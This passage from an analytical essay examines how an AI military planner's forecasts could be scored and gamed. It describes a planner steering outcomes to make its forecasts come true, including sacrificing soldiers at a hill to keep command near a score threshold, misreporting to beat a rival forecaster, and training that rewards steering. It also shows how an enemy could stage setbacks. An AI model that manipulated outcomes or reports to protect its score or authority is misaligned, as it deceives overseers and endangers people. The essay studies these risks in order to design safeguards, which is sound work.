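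For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make this error as small as the overseers like if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes, which is a reason not to reward the planner for joint forecasts over the sixteen combinations of results in a phase. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also offers a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions, using a model that allows for audits.

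Even a small forecast error can be deadly when a decision depends on a cut-off. In an example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecast for these patients is exactly 70%, they don't get the care, and the expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better). If the forecast is any higher, they get the care, but the expected score is at least 0.41. The forecast with the best expected score thus leads to more deaths. A commander who reinforces only positions whose forecast chance of falling is above a fixed level creates the same incentive.

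The overseers can avoid much of this by having the planner seal its scored forecasts for a phase only after the commander has approved the orders, and by keeping those forecasts from the troops until the phase is over. The commander will still want a casualty estimate before approving the phase, so the planner can give an unscored one. If the sealed estimate differs much from it, the planner should have to explain why. This doesn't stop the planner from recommending orders whose outcomes are easy to predict.

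### Scoring the planner against its rival

Hudson proposes rewarding each of two forecasters for the difference between its own score and the other's. If both correctly estimate that one plan has a 60% chance of success and the other has none, honest forecasts give an expected difference of zero for either plan. Neither forecaster can then expect a higher reward from the plan that is certain to fail. The commander acts on the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If the planner falsely gives the 60% plan no chance, the commander still tries it because the rival forecasts 60%. The planner's expected Brier score is then 0.60, worse than the rival's 0.24.

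It makes sense to believe the optimistic forecaster here because the commander will try a plan whose forecast is too optimistic and discover the error, but will never try one whose forecast is too pessimistic. In a war, soldiers may be killed or wounded in the process. The campaign's evidence total already has the form that Hudson recommends, because it is built from differences in logarithmic scores.

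The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same things. When they don't, a forecaster can gain by lying, as in an example from Chen and colleagues. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and it pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The last forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. A new forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind, where the forecaster has improved nothing and earns nothing. If the forecaster claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to profit by correcting the solar forecast. A planner that knows more than its rival would likewise prefer whichever plan the rival understands least.

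### Evidence, authority and training

How much a planner gains from steering depends on what the overseers do with its score. If they use the score only as evidence, and nobody trained or selected the planner on similar scores, it has no motive to prefer the doomed plan. Its orders may still make its forecasts come true unintentionally, as when a planner that expects a hill to hold also sends plenty of ammunition there. This doesn't cause false alarms, because Ville's inequality requires only that the planner's probabilities be right, whatever made them right. But overseers can then infer less from a low evidence total about how well the planner understands the enemy.

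The campaign's list of responses also makes the planner's authority depend on its score. If the planner acts to keep that authority, it has an incentive to steer outcomes, and the incentive is strongest near a threshold. Suppose the planner will lose control of the fighting units if the adverse total reaches 9. The total is 6, and the last open question is whether the planner's side will hold a hill. Losing the hill would raise the total to 12, and holding it would lower the total to 4.5. Because its control of the units now depends on the hill, the planner may sacrifice far more soldiers there than the hill is worth.

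This can become a problem even if the planner has no such wish. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that can produce steering. If an army keeps only the planners with the best scores, those that happen to favour predictable battles will tend to survive. A good record may also increase a planner's influence, since people are more likely to act on its forecasts if earlier ones were accurate. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, a 2025 paper, models groups whose members decide whether to trust a forecast based on the accuracy of past forecasts.

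*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts who have a stake in the decision for whatever they lose when it goes against them. It is hard to see what would compensate an AI planner for losing command. As Chen and colleagues note, the method also assumes that the decision does not affect the forecasted event, which is rarely true of a military plan.

The most dangerous way to use the score is as a training reward, because over thousands of simulated campaigns, training would strengthen any habit that made results easier to forecast. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simulated agents learned to forecast for a decision-maker who always took the option with the best forecast. Most learned to report much as honest agents would, but some learned to understate how good certain options were, as Othman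 and Sandholm had predicted.

Hudson's experiments found a larger effect. A small AI model forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user relied on the forecasts to choose one. With ordinary training, the model became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all eight rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When the model instead competed against a copy of itself for the better score, both its overall accuracy and the user's results kept improving. This competition removed much of the steering from a model that had already learned it. In the ordinary training, Hudson deliberately created an incentive to steer by letting the model learn directly from its effect on the user's choice, so the experiments don't show how often steering would arise by accident.

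For the valley, the safest arrangement is probably for developers to train the planner on the results of simulated campaigns and to train a separate forecaster, which gives no orders, on accuracy. The overseers would still score the planner's forecasts, but mainly as evidence. If the planner's authority has to depend on its forecasts, the overseers should hide the thresholds from it and have an officer review any order that seems to help a forecast come true more than it helps the brigade.

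### Setbacks that the enemy can stage

The enemy can change outcomes too. Suppose the planner's 20% forecast is right for all twenty questions as long as the enemy fights normally. In a typical campaign four setbacks happen, and the evidence total ends at 2⁴ × 0.75¹⁶ = 0.16, clearly in the planner's favour. Now suppose the enemy has captured the list of questions and knows that the brigade will withdraw if the total reaches 13.5. It causes one extra setback in each phase with as little effort as it can, for instance by mining the supply road in phase one and shelling the river crossings in phase four. Each staged setback replaces a factor of 0.75 with a factor of 2. With nine setbacks instead of four, the total is 21.6, as in the invented campaign.

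The planner did fail to foresee that the enemy would go after these targets. But in their earlier calculation, the overseers took the 21.6 as a sign that the chance of closing the pass had fallen from 75% to 45%. A few mines on a road hardly affect that chance, so the brigade might abandon a sound plan for very little reason.

An enemy preparing a trap would instead let the forecasts succeed. If the first four phases pass without a setback, the total falls to 0.75¹⁶, or 0.01, which favours the planner by 100 to 1. The commander then confidently sends the whole brigade to the pass, where the enemy has gathered its forces. Even if all four setbacks in phase five happen, the total rises only to 0.16. Dividing the sceptic's starting capital between the phases, as suggested earlier for long quiet spells, would bring the total to 4.7, still far below 20.

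Keeping the questions secret helps somewhat. An enemy that doesn't know about the 24-hour rule may close the road for only ten hours. But any competent enemy officer can guess that the bridge and the supply road matter, and hiding the threshold protects little against an enemy that causes as many easy setbacks as it can.

Drawing four questions out of twelve, as suggested earlier to keep the planner careful, also makes staging setbacks less effective. If the clerk draws them after the phase has ended, a staged setback counts only a third of the time, so the enemy would have to stage fifteen on average to add five to the record. The enemy may still be able to do this if each setback takes only a few mines. The draw also helps less if one easy action causes several setbacks, as when a closed road leaves the guns without shells and delays the floating bridge.

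The overseers can also prefer events that would be hard or damaging for the enemy to stage. The enemy must risk soldiers and beat the guard to capture the bridge, but it can close a road with very little effort. The same applies to events that look like good news. An enemy setting a trap can easily abandon a village but will be reluctant to sacrifice its artillery, so questions about how many guns it has lost protect better against a trap than questions about ground alone.

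However, the overseers should sometimes ask a question even if the enemy can cause a setback without giving anything up. In phase two, the enemy can do this by keeping its battalions on its own side of the river. The overseers should still ask about the crossing because the plan depends on it. If the enemy stays put, the plan is in trouble whatever the enemy's motive. The overseers should avoid questions where a staged setback would look bad but do little harm, such as a one-day road closure when the ridge has supplies for a week.

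If the overseers need some of these easily staged questions, they can keep a separate total for them. In the example with five staged setbacks, suppose this group contains only the five questions the enemy exploited. Their total is 2⁵ = 32, while the other fifteen questions, with four setbacks, give 2⁴ × 0.75¹¹ = 0.68. The gap suggests that someone may be staging setbacks, but a planner that is bad at forecasting road closures would produce the same pattern. The overseers have to sort the questions into the two groups before phase one, or the planner could blame the enemy for any failed forecast. They should also look at how the enemy closed the roads. If it took unusual risks for closures that gained it nothing militarily, staging becomes the more likely explanation.
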